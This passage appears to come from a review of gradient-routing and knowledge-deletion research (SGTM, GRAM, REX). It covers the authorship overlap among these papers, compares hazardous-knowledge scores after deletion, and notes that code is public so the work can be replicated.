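The research on routing during training also comes from a small group of researchers. Alex Cloud is an author of the original gradient routing paper and of the SGTM and GRAM papers. The study of entangled representations reuses the SGTM set-up but omits the deletion, and its first author also worked on the original method. Jin and colleagues, who work elsewhere, tried SGTM's gradient rule inside their own method. Intern-S2's hazardous score after the deletion was 68.4 percent with that rule and 64.3 percent with the full version of REX. However, the model had already learned the material, and SGTM was not designed for that case. Shilov and colleagues have published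 their code, and their Wikipedia model is small enough for an outside team to retrain it and repeat the deletion.
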